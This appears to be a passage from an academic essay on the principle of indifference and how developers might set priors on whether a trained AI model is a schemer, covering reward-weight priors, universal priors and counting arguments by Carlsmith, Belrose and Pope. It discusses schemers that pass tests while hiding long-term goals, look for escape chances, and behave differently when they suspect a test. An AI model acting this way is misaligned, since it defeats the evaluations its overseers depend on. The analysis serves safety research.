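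Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that no distribution is neutral between all such choices. The proof uses an interval from 0 to 2, the same range as the edges of van Fraassen's cubes. If a distribution stays the same however one cuts the interval into equal pieces and reorders them, it must give equal pieces equal probability. The range from 0 to 1 therefore gets 1/2, and the range from 0 to 1/2 gets 1/4. But if one squeezes the range from 0 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1/2, and stretches the other half to fill the rest, the range from 0 to 1/2 now has a probability of 1/2. No distribution can therefore stay the same under both reordering and stretching. Averaging over all possible distributions doesn't avoid the problem, because one still has to decide which ranges count as equally large, and the set of distributions doesn't settle that.

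Observing the system may not settle its discount factor either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who want the same thing but discount the future differently. In a toy environment with only two experts, the researchers found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour for every combination of discount factors they tried across the range from 0 to 1. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full sets of experts, only the true discount factors fitted, so data from more experts can remove the ambiguity.

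An assistant's prior over its user's goals has the same weakness. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies game, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A robot with a uniform prior over θ makes 50 of each instead of 90 of one kind. But its designer could also describe the human's goal by an exchange rate, the number of staples that one paperclip is worth, which is θ/(1 − θ). If the robot knows only that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, this rate lies between 1/9 and 9. With a uniform prior over that rate, the robot's average estimate of θ is about 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. With a uniform prior over the number of paperclips that one staple is worth, the average is about 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. The same arithmetic appears in a puzzle about mixing wine and water, which van Fraassen takes from the mathematician Richard von Mises.

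### Priors over reward weights

When a reward function has many parts, designers often use a prior that looks even-handed. Bou and colleagues, for example, put the same bell curve, centred on zero, on every feature's weight. Whether such a prior is even-handed depends on how the designers describe the features.

The prior does stay the same when the features are rotated. For example, if the features are scores for accuracy (a) and politeness (b), a rotation could replace them with the blends (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The weights on these blends have the same prior as the weights on the original scores, so two developers who use different rotations will draw the same conclusions from the same data.

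Rescaling a feature, however, can change the credences. Suppose a model always picks the text with the higher reward, and it picks one that scores a point higher than the alternative on both accuracy and politeness. Under the prior, the developer's credence that the model values accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, and so does the credence that it values politeness. Suppose instead that the developer had recorded accuracy out of 100 rather than out of 10, so that the same text scored 10 points higher on accuracy, and had put the same bell curve on the new weight. After the same choice, the credence that the model values accuracy would be about 97%, and the credence that it values politeness only about 53%.

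Duplicating a feature has a similar effect. If accuracy appears twice in the list, its two weights add up, and their sum has a wider spread than the single weight on politeness. The same choice then gives about 80% for accuracy and 70% for politeness. A hundred copies of accuracy would be equivalent to multiplying its score by ten. This is the continuous counterpart of splitting schemers into many goals, since whatever the list describes in more detail gets more weight. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a language model's internal representation may contain many features that rise and fall together without being identical.

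Statisticians know this problem from ordinary regression. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) considers what happens when someone predicting people's weight from their height changes the height from metres to centimetres. The usual fitting method with this kind of prior is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) shows that rotating the features leaves ridge regression's predictions unchanged, but other invertible changes, such as rescaling, can change them.

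In reward learning, using the wrong scale can lead to poor performance. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) examines an earlier method in which a learner imitates an expert by matching the expert's average features. The method's guarantee of good performance depends on knowing how the features are scaled. The learner can do arbitrarily worse than the expert if it falls slightly short on a feature that matters far more than the assumed scale implies.

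Height has familiar units, but features taken from a neural network often have no natural ones. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) discusses features that measure how a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. In layers followed by a normalisation step, multiplying the weights by some number k leaves the output unchanged but divides these features by k. Bou and colleagues use a different kind of feature, the model's representation of a text, but its scale is similarly arbitrary. One could double a coordinate of the representation and halve every weight later applied to it without changing the model's output. The g-prior addresses this by scaling the prior to the features as they appear in the data. This removes the dependence on units, but makes the prior depend on which texts the developer collected.

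Enough varied data will outweigh any of these priors. But if accuracy and politeness always rise and fall together in the data, the prior still determines how much influence the developer attributes to each, and therefore what the developer expects when one is high and the other is low.

### Splitting human goals too finely

Designers of AI systems still run into this problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a robot that tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide variety of possible goals, rather than learn what they want. For each possible goal, the robot estimates how well a person could attain it, as a number between 0 and 1. It raises each number to a fixed exponent, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum to get the person's power. A person who is sure to attain whichever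 of k goals they choose has a power of log₂ k. One of the paper's axioms requires the measure to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, so every goal on the list counts equally.

Suppose the robot can keep only one of two rooms open, a kitchen or a workshop, and the rooms and the person's wishes are the same in each of the following cases. If the robot's list contains one goal for cooking and one for carpentry, each room gives the person a power of 0 and the robot has no preference. If the list contains eight dishes and one kind of furniture, the kitchen gives a power of 3 and the workshop 0, so the robot keeps the kitchen open. If it contains eight dishes and 16 kinds of furniture, the kitchen still gives 3 but the workshop gives 4, so the robot keeps the workshop open.

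Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that misspecifying the set of goals can distort the measure, for instance when some goals are much broader than others or come in many more variations. They suggest deriving the goals from the robot's model of the world, in the simplest case by treating each possible state of the world as one goal. This stops a designer from adding goals by hand, but the number of goals then depends on how finely the model distinguishes states. A model that records the filling of every sandwich but only whether the workshop is in use would still favour the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham also list the model's granularity among the choices that could go wrong.

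The weights in this measure are not credences, since the robot forms no beliefs about what people want. But Heitzig and Potham also suggest an intermediate approach, in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and learns them over time. It then replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by its current credences. If that robot began with equal credences over the listed goals, a goal divided into many entries on the list would also start with more credence.

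### What has to give way

These cases combine several judgements of symmetry with the rule that symmetric hypotheses get equal credence. The results contradict each other, so either the rule or at least one of the judgements is false.

One good argument against the judgements does not use numbers. Suppose the evidence supports "the model has the intended values" exactly as strongly as "it does not", and also exactly as strongly as "it is a schemer". Then it must support "it is a schemer" exactly as strongly as "it does not have the intended values". But reward-seekers and bad mixtures don't have the intended values either, so the broader claim must have more support than the narrower one unless the evidence gives those hypotheses no support. Eva makes the same point about the cubes with a bet. Someone equally confident that a face's area is between 1 and 2 square feet and that it is between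 1 and 4 would pay nothing to exchange a million-dollar bet on the narrower range for one on the wider range, which seems plainly irrational.

A defender of the principle can accept this and say that people have misapplied it, because at least one of the symmetries was not real. The developer then needs a way to tell which symmetry is real. Finding no reason to favour either side is not enough, because the developer found none in any of these cases.

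The other option is to read the judgements more weakly. Rinard's version of the principle applies whenever a person's reasons favour neither of two propositions over the other, which can happen when the support for the two is incomparable as well as when it is equal. On this reading the judgements do not conflict. A developer may have no more reason to believe that the AI has the intended values than that it lacks them, or than that it is scheming, without having to conclude that scheming is as well supported as all the unintended motives combined. But then the judgements cannot require equal point credences, because no coherent set of credences could give the intended values both 1/2 and 1/4. The philosopher James M. Joyce, whose view Rinard discusses and rejects, concludes that treating hypotheses equally can mean giving each the same range of credences instead of the same number.

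## Proposed rules for choosing the right division

To get a single credence from the principle of indifference, a developer has to apply it to one division of the hypotheses and have a reason for choosing that division. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Christopher Meacham describes three ways to apply the principle. Applying it to every division leads to contradictions. Letting people apply it to whichever division they like permits almost any credence. Applying it to one particular division needs a justification. It isn't enough that the division is natural in some way, because that alone gives no reason to spread credence equally among its parts.

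Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways to justify a choice of division. Some give definite numbers, but usually only after a further choice that the evidence does not settle.

### Invariance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that credences should stay the same under any change that leaves the problem the same, such as a change in the unit of length when the problem does not mention one. He called a set of such changes a transformation group. Sometimes only one distribution stays the same under all of them. Bertrand's question about a random chord, for example, mentions neither the size nor the position of the circle. Jaynes imagined someone tossing straws onto a circle from far away, and showed that if size and position make no difference, credence must be uniform over the chord's distance from the centre. The probability that the chord is longer than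 the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is then 1/2.

For a positive quantity of unknown scale, multiplying both ends of a range by the same number should leave the range's credence unchanged. Credence must then be uniform over the quantity's logarithm. This removes the conflict between length, area and volume in the cube puzzle, because squaring or cubing a length only doubles or triples its logarithm.

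A developer who has no idea of the time scale on which a system plans could use the same rule for the system's horizon. This is the logarithmic prior that gave a probability of 1/2 to a horizon above 10 steps, given limits of 1 and 100 steps. The rule does not set these limits, but it needs them because it gives every tenfold range the same credence, and without limits there are infinitely many such ranges. The cube example has no lower limit, and the credences depend on which one is chosen. The credence that the edge is at most 1 cm is 0.87 if the smallest possible edge is 0.01 cm, and 0.93 if it is 0.0001 cm.

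Symmetry can also narrow the choice of prior without settling it. In the office-supplies game, a designer who has no information that distinguishes paperclips from staples should get the same prior after swapping their names. The robot's average estimate of θ, the worth of a paperclip, is then 1/2, which rules out the priors that led it to make 90 of one item. But if θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, a uniform prior over θ gives a credence of 0.125 to values above 0.8, and a uniform prior over the logarithm of the exchange rate gives 0.18. Both priors are symmetric, but the robot would learn different things from the human's first move under each.

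Invariance under relabelling gives each of the four hypotheses about the model a credence of 1/4. However, the rule applies only to a list of hypotheses that has already been chosen, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to split scheming into separate hypotheses for different goals.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed a rule that starts from how a parameter affects the data. If x is the data and θ is the parameter, the Jeffreys prior has the density

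p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[(d log P(x | θ)/dθ)²].

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which is large where a small change in θ greatly changes the probabilities of the possible observations. If one describes the parameter by another quantity φ, then √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|. The factor |dθ/dφ| also appears in the change-of-variables formula for densities, so two developers who use different parameterisations will reach the same credences.

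Jeffreys' rule solves the problem of units for reward weights. Suppose a reward depends on one feature with weight w, and the model chooses between texts that differ by d on that feature. If its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1, the Jeffreys prior for w is proportional to 1/cosh(dw/2). Recording the feature out of 100 instead of out of 10 makes d ten times as large and the plausible weights ten times as small, so the developer's conclusions stay the same.

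But d also depends on which texts the developer plans to show the model. The prior credence that w is above 2 or below −2 is 45% if the texts differ by 1 point, and 6% if they differ by 3 points. So the developer's choice of test changes their opinion about the model's values before any test has taken place.

Jeffreys' rule has a more serious problem when the data cannot distinguish two values of a parameter. If accuracy and politeness always rise and fall together, the model's choices depend only on the sum of their weights, so the Fisher information about the difference between the weights is zero. With several parameters, the Jeffreys density is the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. Here that determinant is zero everywhere, so the formula does not define a prior over both weights. The developer can apply the rule to the sum alone, but needs another source of credences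 about the difference. The rule also cannot supply credences within each of Skalse and Abate's cells of reward functions that fit the same data, which are the hypotheses for which a developer most needs a prior.

### Explanatory priority

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes applying indifference to the explanatorily more basic variable. Under this rule, if one quantity explains another, a person spreads credence evenly over the possible values of the first and derives credences about the second from that distribution.

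Huemer wants this rule to show why people can learn from experience. *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, a popular version of the paper, gives the example of someone who has met several honey badgers, all of them mean, and wonders about the next one. A developer who has seen a model pass ten tests is in a similar position. If the developer starts with equal credences in every possible sequence of passes and failures, ten passes leave two equally probable sequences of eleven results, so the credence that the model will pass the next test is still 1/2. If the developer instead spreads credence evenly over the model's underlying pass rate, the credence in another pass after n passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten. The pass rate helps to explain the sequence, so Huemer's rule favours 11/12. This is an advantage over equal credences in sequences, which would make learning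 impossible. But the calculation assumes that the next test resembles the others, so it does not show whether a schemer would behave differently after release.

The rule is harder to apply to values. If a programmer sets a planning system's discount factor, the horizon follows from it, so the discount factor is more basic, and uniform credence over it gives a probability of 1/11 that the horizon is more than 10 steps. But if a system learned to care about the future through training, its discount factor and its horizon are two descriptions of the same tendency, and neither explains the other. The same goes for the worth of a paperclip and its exchange rate with staples.

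Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* gives an example that rules out any appeal to a more natural description. A stranger is thinking of two claims, P and Q, which cannot both be true but could both be false, and won't reveal what they are. Someone who considers P and its negation has no reason to favour either, and the same goes for Q and its negation. Equal credences would give P and Q 1/2 each and leave nothing for the possibility that both are false. Only the stranger knows what the claims are about, so nobody else can judge which one is explanatorily basic.

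For the four hypotheses, one might argue that indifference should apply to goals because goals explain behaviour, although it is disputed whether AI systems have explanatorily basic goals. Goals also have causes, including the training data and the network's starting weights. The developer knows the distribution from which the software draws those weights, so credences about them should follow the known chances rather than indifference. But nobody can calculate what share of the possible starting weights would lead to scheming, so knowing these chances does not give the developer a usable probability of scheming.

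Even a basic variable can be measured on different scales. Meacham invents a unit called the holdon, in which an object's height is the logarithm of its height in metres. Someone who decides that height is more basic than area still has to choose between uniform credence over metres and uniform credence over holdons. The reasoning behind the rule also has a gap. If length determines area, coherence already requires credences about area to agree with credences about length, but it doesn't follow that the credences about length should be uniform.

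### Program length

Another proposal is to describe every hypothesis as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive these weights from indifference between the two values of each bit, rather than from a preference for simplicity.

Their example is a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose the first bit of a code separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates apples from oranges, so that the carrot is 0, the apple 10 and the orange 11. Indifference about each bit gives the carrot a credence of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with a three-letter alphabet and one letter for each object would give all three 1/3, because the code determines which distinctions the principle of indifference applies to.

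In general, suppose someone feeds a computer random bits from a fair coin. The chance that they begin with a particular program of length L is 2⁻ᴸ. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most 1. The weight of a hypothesis h is the total chance of all the programs that produce it:

w(h) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that produce h.

When the computer is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs given a suitable interpreter, this is called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. It puts the hypotheses on a common scale, and dividing scheming into more specific hypotheses no longer makes it more probable. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe scheming for an unspecified goal and another 6 bits to name one of 64 goals. Each specific hypothesis then has a weight of 2⁻²⁶, and the 64 weights add up to 2⁻²⁰, the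 weight of the general hypothesis.

This bears on counting arguments, which infer that a trained system probably schemes because many possible goals would lead it to scheme. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes have replied to critics of these arguments that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same measure. For example, of all 30-bit strings, 1,024 begin with a given 20-bit program and only 16 begin with a given 26-bit program. Giving more weight to the simpler hypothesis is therefore the same as counting the strings that produce it. A counting argument that uses this measure depends on the choice of machine, but not on how someone listed the goals.

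If machine A can run machine B's programs after reading an interpreter of c bits, then each hypothesis has at least 2⁻ᶜ times as much weight on A as on B. This difference eventually matters little for predicting a sequence, because wrong predictions eliminate hypotheses whatever their initial weights. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the length of the shortest program for a computable sequence limits the number of wrong predictions, and that changing the machine changes this length by at most a constant.

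The constant matters when hypotheses agree about everything observed, because it then stays in their odds. Suppose two developers consider only intended values and scheming. On the first developer's machine, intended values take 100 bits to describe and scheming takes 103, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of intended values and the credence in scheming is 0.11. The second developer's machine has a short built-in command for gaining power, so intended values take 104 bits and scheming takes 100. The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of scheming, and the credence in scheming is 0.94. With the values in the earlier release table, the first developer should release the model fully and the second should withhold it.

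The developers' odds differ by a factor of 128. If they had the harder test from the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of one third for each independent pass, the second developer would also release the model fully after five passes. If a schemer would always recognise the test and pass it as often as any other model, the factor of 128 would remain however many times they ran it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and reward functions implies that simplicity also leaves the odds between a person's values and their exact reverse close to even.

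Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly an unlucky choice of machine can affect decisions. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights all computable environments with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π and any small number ε, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior as follows:

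1. They take an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ.
2. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
3. They give ν and ξ relative weights of 1 and ε, so the agent's credence in ν is 1/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so its credence in ν never changes. Departing from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% confident in ν and expects at most 0.0099 from departing from π. It will follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike gives the example of a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. An agent with a dogmatic prior for this policy would keep following it, even though random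 guessing would get half the bits right.

Similarly, a developer who is confident that a model would cause a catastrophe after release will withhold it, and so will never see how it behaves after release. Leike finds that agents which explore more can overcome a bad prior. But an agent that is guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every environment must also try traps from which it cannot recover, and a full release could be one of them.

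Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which every policy looks equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, m. Every program for their machine starts with m arbitrary bits, one for each step, that determine whether the machine reverses the agent's action at that step. Because the bits are random, the agent's choices don't affect its expected rewards. So a prior can treat bits evenly and still be useless for making decisions.

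These machines are contrived, so one response is to require a natural one. Leike reports that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define naturalness by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the definition needed a stable distribution over the machines, and none exists. Another suggestion is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. As Leike points out, the standard machine must still be chosen. This rule would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors either. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one, and the ordinary machine can run the dogmatic one with a short interpreter if the policy is simple.

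### Defending the principle without a preferred division

Some philosophers defend the principle without saying which division is right. Roger White argues that the symmetry judgements in the cube puzzle cannot all be true, so the puzzle doesn't refute the principle. His argument, applied earlier to the AI model's values, has two premises. The first is that if A has the same support as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same support as C. The second is that a broader claim has more support than a narrower one if the extra possibilities it covers are still open. Together they imply that at least one of the judgements is wrong, but they don't show which one.

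White defines two claims as symmetrical when a person has no more reason to believe one than the other. This relation is probably not transitive, meaning that a claim can be symmetrical with each of two others that are not symmetrical with each other. Suppose an urn contains marbles of unknown colours. A person may have no more reason to expect a black marble than a white one, and no more reason to expect a black marble than one of a particular shade of white, but they have more reason to expect a white marble than one of that shade. White could reply that black has more support than the particular shade because it covers more of the range of possible colours, but the person has no reason to think that the marbles are spread evenly over that range. The support for black seems incomparable with the support for either white hypothesis. If White instead counts only equal support as symmetry,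 the first premise is safe, but the developer has to show that the support is equal before applying the principle.

Meacham objects that White does not say what makes reasons balanced. If having no more reason for A than for B just means that one ought to give them equal credence, the principle is trivial. If it means that A and B cover equal amounts of the space of possibilities, someone has to justify how that space is measured. White says the principle is not arbitrary, because it bases credences on facts about reasons and not merely on the structure of a list. Meacham answers that the choice between divisions has become a choice between accounts of reasons. This is a serious problem for the developer, who may have studied the training records thoroughly and still have no standard for judging whether the records support two hypotheses equally.

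Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, gives a practical argument that a person should follow the principle to minimise their worst-case expected loss. Suppose the loss is −log₂ of the credence they gave to whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. Equal credences in four hypotheses guarantee a loss of 2, while credences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 risk a loss of about 3.3. Williamson also considers a version in which the loss is inaccuracy, but prefers the practical version because the inaccuracy version conflicts with evidentialism, roughly the view that only evidence should determine belief.

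This argument gives definite credences once the hypotheses are listed, but those credences depend on the list. It also works only if the loss is symmetric across the hypotheses, and the losses from releasing an AI model are not. In the release table, equal credences in the four hypotheses lead to a limited release, which is worth −5 if the model is a schemer. Withholding the model is worth 0 in every case, so a developer who wanted only to avoid the worst result in that table would have no reason to use equal credences.

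Novack takes the opposite approach to White and accepts all the judgements of symmetry. If a person is ignorant of anything relevant to two claims, Novack argues, it is hard to see how their evidence could favour one of them, so the fault must lie in White's premises. Symmetry between each claim in a series and the next does not guarantee symmetry between the first and the last. Novack illustrates this with an example from Branden Fitelson, in which a witness has glimpsed a getaway car and the police show them a series of colour samples. The witness can't tell any sample from the next, and so has no more reason to pick either. But they can easily tell the first sample from the thousandth, and may have much more reason to pick the first.

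The cubes do not form a gradual series like this, so White's premise might still hold for them. Novack therefore also argues that someone who knows nothing about the stranger's claims P and Q may rationally favour neither P nor its negation, and neither Q nor its negation. Novack can keep the principle by requiring only that people not favour either of two symmetric claims, which they can do by suspending judgement. But Novack then has to reject the view that degrees of belief should always obey the laws of probability. A developer who accepted this defence would have no credences to use in calculating expected value.

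Novack also notes that, given some modest assumptions, denying the principle is equivalent to a version of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational state of belief. In *How to be indifferent*, however, Liu offers one defence of the principle for permissivists and another for impermissivists, who think that the evidence always determines a single rational set of credences. Each defence follows arguments that its side already uses. Liu argues that the problem of multiple divisions is a case of a wider challenge that both sides already face.

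A permissivist could say that developers may reasonably use different divisions, as long as each developer uses the same one consistently. Two developers with credences of 1/4 and 3/4 in scheming could then both be rational and make different decisions about the same model. An impermissivist could say that one of them must be wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which. Either reply may save the principle from contradiction, but the developer still doesn't know which credence to use.

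Eva replaces numbers with comparisons, such as being more confident in one claim than in another. Eva rejects the rule that people should be equally confident in claims about which they have no evidence, and proposes that they make no comparison between such claims. A developer would then not judge scheming to be more likely than intended values, less likely or equally likely. This avoids the contradiction because equal confidence in A and B, and in B and C, requires equal confidence in A and C, but the same is not true of missing comparisons.

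Eva proves that, under this rule, a person with no evidence about any set of alternatives should be more confident in one claim than in another only when the second logically implies the first and not the reverse. The proof assumes that someone at least as confident in A as in B is at least as confident that B is false as that A is false. So the developer should be more confident that the model is "a schemer or a reward-seeker" than that it is a schemer, but should not compare their confidence in scheming with their confidence in reward-seeking.

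New evidence can produce further comparisons. After learning E, a person should be more confident in A than in B if they were already more confident in "A and E" than in "B and E". Suppose the developer's model passes the harder test, which has a likelihood ratio of one third. If the developer was more confident in "not a schemer, and passes" than in "a schemer, and passes", they should now be more confident that the model is not a schemer than that it is. In a similar example with marbles, Eva finds this kind of prior judgement compelling because the evidence is much more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

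But the developer's starting judgement is a substantive assumption, because in terms of credences it holds only if the prior credence in scheming is below 0.75. Eva acknowledges that defenders of imprecise credences may regard adding such a judgement as cheating. A developer who has no basis for that limit can't make the judgement or learn from the test in this way. Even a developer who can make it gets only a ranking of the hypotheses, without numerical credences.

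### Numbers and constraints

The table shows what each proposal gives for two of the running examples. The last column assumes a horizon between 1 and 100 steps.

| Proposal | The four hypotheses about the model | Credence that the horizon is more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Jaynes | 1/4 each, given that list | 1/2 |
| Jeffreys | no number | depends on the planned observations |
| Huemer | no number without a basic level and a scale | 1/11 if the discount factor is basic |
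| Program length | a different set of numbers for each machine | a different number for each machine |
| Williamson | 1/4 each, given that list | depends on how one divides the range |
| White | some of the symmetry judgements are false | the same constraint |
| Novack | belief should not lean towards either of two symmetric claims | the same constraint |
| Liu | one or several rational answers, depending on one's view of rationality | the same |
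| Eva | only comparisons between broader and narrower claims, if there is no evidence | the same constraint |

The proposals that give a number require the developer to choose something else first, such as a list, a plan of observations or a machine. The constraints don't require that choice, but they allow too wide a range of credences to guide a release. For instance, the developer must be at least as confident that the model lacks the intended values as that it is a schemer. This allows any credence in scheming from 0 to 1, and each of the three options in the release table is best somewhere in that range.

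## Counting arguments about the goals that training produces

Many arguments that a trained AI system will scheme start from the number of goals that would lead it to scheme. These counting arguments infer that a system probably has some property because most possible systems have it. They resemble the principle of indifference and share its main difficulty, which is that the count depends on how one divides the possibilities. But a developer also knows something about how training works, and that knowledge could favour some goals over others regardless of how the possibilities are divided.

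### Carlsmith's two arguments

A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to gain power, and so does one that wants to preserve a dying language. If good behaviour in training leads to power, both have a reason to behave well. A system that behaves well for some other reason needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions or getting reward.

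Carlsmith bases two arguments on this difference. The strict argument is that more schemers than non-schemers would get high reward, so, other things equal, one should expect training to select a schemer. The hazy argument is that there seem to be "lots of ways" to be a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial credence unless there is further reason to think training would avoid it.

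A formula helps to separate the two arguments:

odds of scheming = N × r,

where N is the number of goals that would lead to scheming, and r is the average probability of one such goal divided by the total probability of all other goals. The strict argument gives every goal the same probability. With 1,000 schemer goals and 10 others, r is 1/10 and the odds of scheming are 100 to 1. The hazy argument leaves r open. If r is 1/100, the credence in scheming is 0.91. If r is 1/1,000 it is 0.5, and if r is 1/10,000 it is 0.09. Someone who can't rule out any of these values should take scheming seriously.

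But we can infer little from N without knowing r. Splitting every schemer goal into two more specific ones doubles N and, if the total credence in scheming stays the same, halves r. The strict argument reaches its conclusion by letting N grow while r stays fixed.

Carlsmith finds the hazy argument more compelling but admits that it is "not especially principled". Carlsmith's credence of about 0.25 is far below what a strict count would give, partly because a count leaves out the pressures that training applies. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as working out why reward serves a distant goal and checking for chances to escape, which may lower their scores. Before a model understands that it is in training, training also penalises any long-term goal for which the model gives up reward.

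Behaving well in training may not protect a schemer's goal. Training keeps adjusting the model, and if every schemer goal produces the same behaviour in training, the reward does not favour keeping any particular one. Carlsmith thinks the risk of scheming rises with more powerful models, and that developers could lower it by training on shorter tasks.

Carlsmith also considers two ways a model might become a schemer during training. It might acquire a long-term goal early because that goal happens to produce good enough behaviour, then start scheming once it understands its situation. Or training might turn a model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to improve its score. The number of possible schemer goals matters in both cases, since training can more easily find a common kind of goal. But both also depend on the order in which a model acquires its goals and abilities, which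 a count of finished models does not include.

### The parallel with overfitting

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied on the blog AI Optimists with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but gets new ones wrong. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

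One example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from problems to answers, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. That leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions that get all the training problems right.

If each of those functions were equally likely, training would teach the network nothing about any other problem. Its chance of getting a new problem right would be 1 in 19,999, so it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million by luck. Roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 of the functions get more than half of the new problems right. Belrose and Pope note that standard software can't compute this proportion, but it can be found by taking logarithms. Yet networks trained on these problems do generalise. In Huemer's honey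 badger example, equal credence in every sequence of observations also made learning impossible.

Belrose and Pope reject the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that do. They rewarded networks for fitting the training data and failing on other data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Many had weights similar to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, also usually generalise better than narrow ones, the opposite of what we would expect from counting functions.

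This is strong evidence against giving equal credence to all functions that fit the training data, but much weaker evidence against scheming. An overfitted network fails the first test that contains new problems, whereas a capable schemer passes because it can solve them and looking good serves its goals. Good results on new problems of the same kind therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a schemer and any other capable model. Steven Byrnes made the related point, in reply to the essay, that if a system can scheme, almost any goal is compatible with solving all the problems in training.

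Belrose and Pope nevertheless conclude that the credence in spontaneous scheming should be very low, perhaps 0.1% or less. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% means lowering the odds from 1:3 to 1:999, which would require evidence that favours other hypotheses by 333 to 1. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't supply such evidence, and the credence then depends on whatever other reasons there are.

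A defender of the hazy argument could add that a high credence in overfitting was once reasonable. Before researchers had trained large networks, many expected networks with more parameters than data points to overfit. They were wrong because training has a bias they didn't know about. That bias may not also work against schemers. For instance, if training favours simple functions, it could still favour a schemer with a simple goal.

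Belrose and Pope propose two biases that would make training less likely to produce schemers. First, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape. Second, deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The second argument has become weaker since 2024, because models now reason in writing over many steps and no longer have to fit a whole chain into one pass through the network. The first also looks weaker, because in the example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 adapted its coding style to what it took to be a test. That is far from scheming, but it is the kind of change in behaviour that the first argument treats as unlikely.

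### Whether there are goals to count

Even if one can't count functions, one might still be able to count goals. Huemer's rule would allow this if goals are explanatorily basic, since it applies indifference to whatever explains the rest. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way "goal realism". On one version, a system contains a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Changing the contents of the slot from "obey instructions" to "make paperclips" would direct the same abilities at a new goal. If training filled the slot more or less at random, it would make sense to count the possible contents.

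Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism instead. On this view, a trained system has learned many habits and rules of thumb, each active in certain contexts, and people may find it convenient to summarise the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. The behaviour is then explanatorily prior to the goal, so Huemer's rule wouldn't permit applying the principle of indifference to goals.

On one engineering argument, there is little reason to expect training to produce a network with a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that could serve any goal. Such an engine would have to keep information that is useless for the goal it actually has, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task also usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

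Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. Their example is a hospital planner that prompts a language model for possible plans for an operation, scores each plan with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think that as the number of plans grows, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than pursue the goal of avoiding lawsuits by any means, including blackmail. The planner's behaviour depends on both the language model's plans and the classifier, so the objective alone would be a poor guide to it.

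The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will do, but some AI systems may still have goals that explain their actions. People usually buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and believe the ticket will get them there. It seems we can explain an AI agent's actions in the same way if it writes down a goal, makes a plan and revises the plan when it fails, whatever produced the goal. Belrose and Pope accept that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

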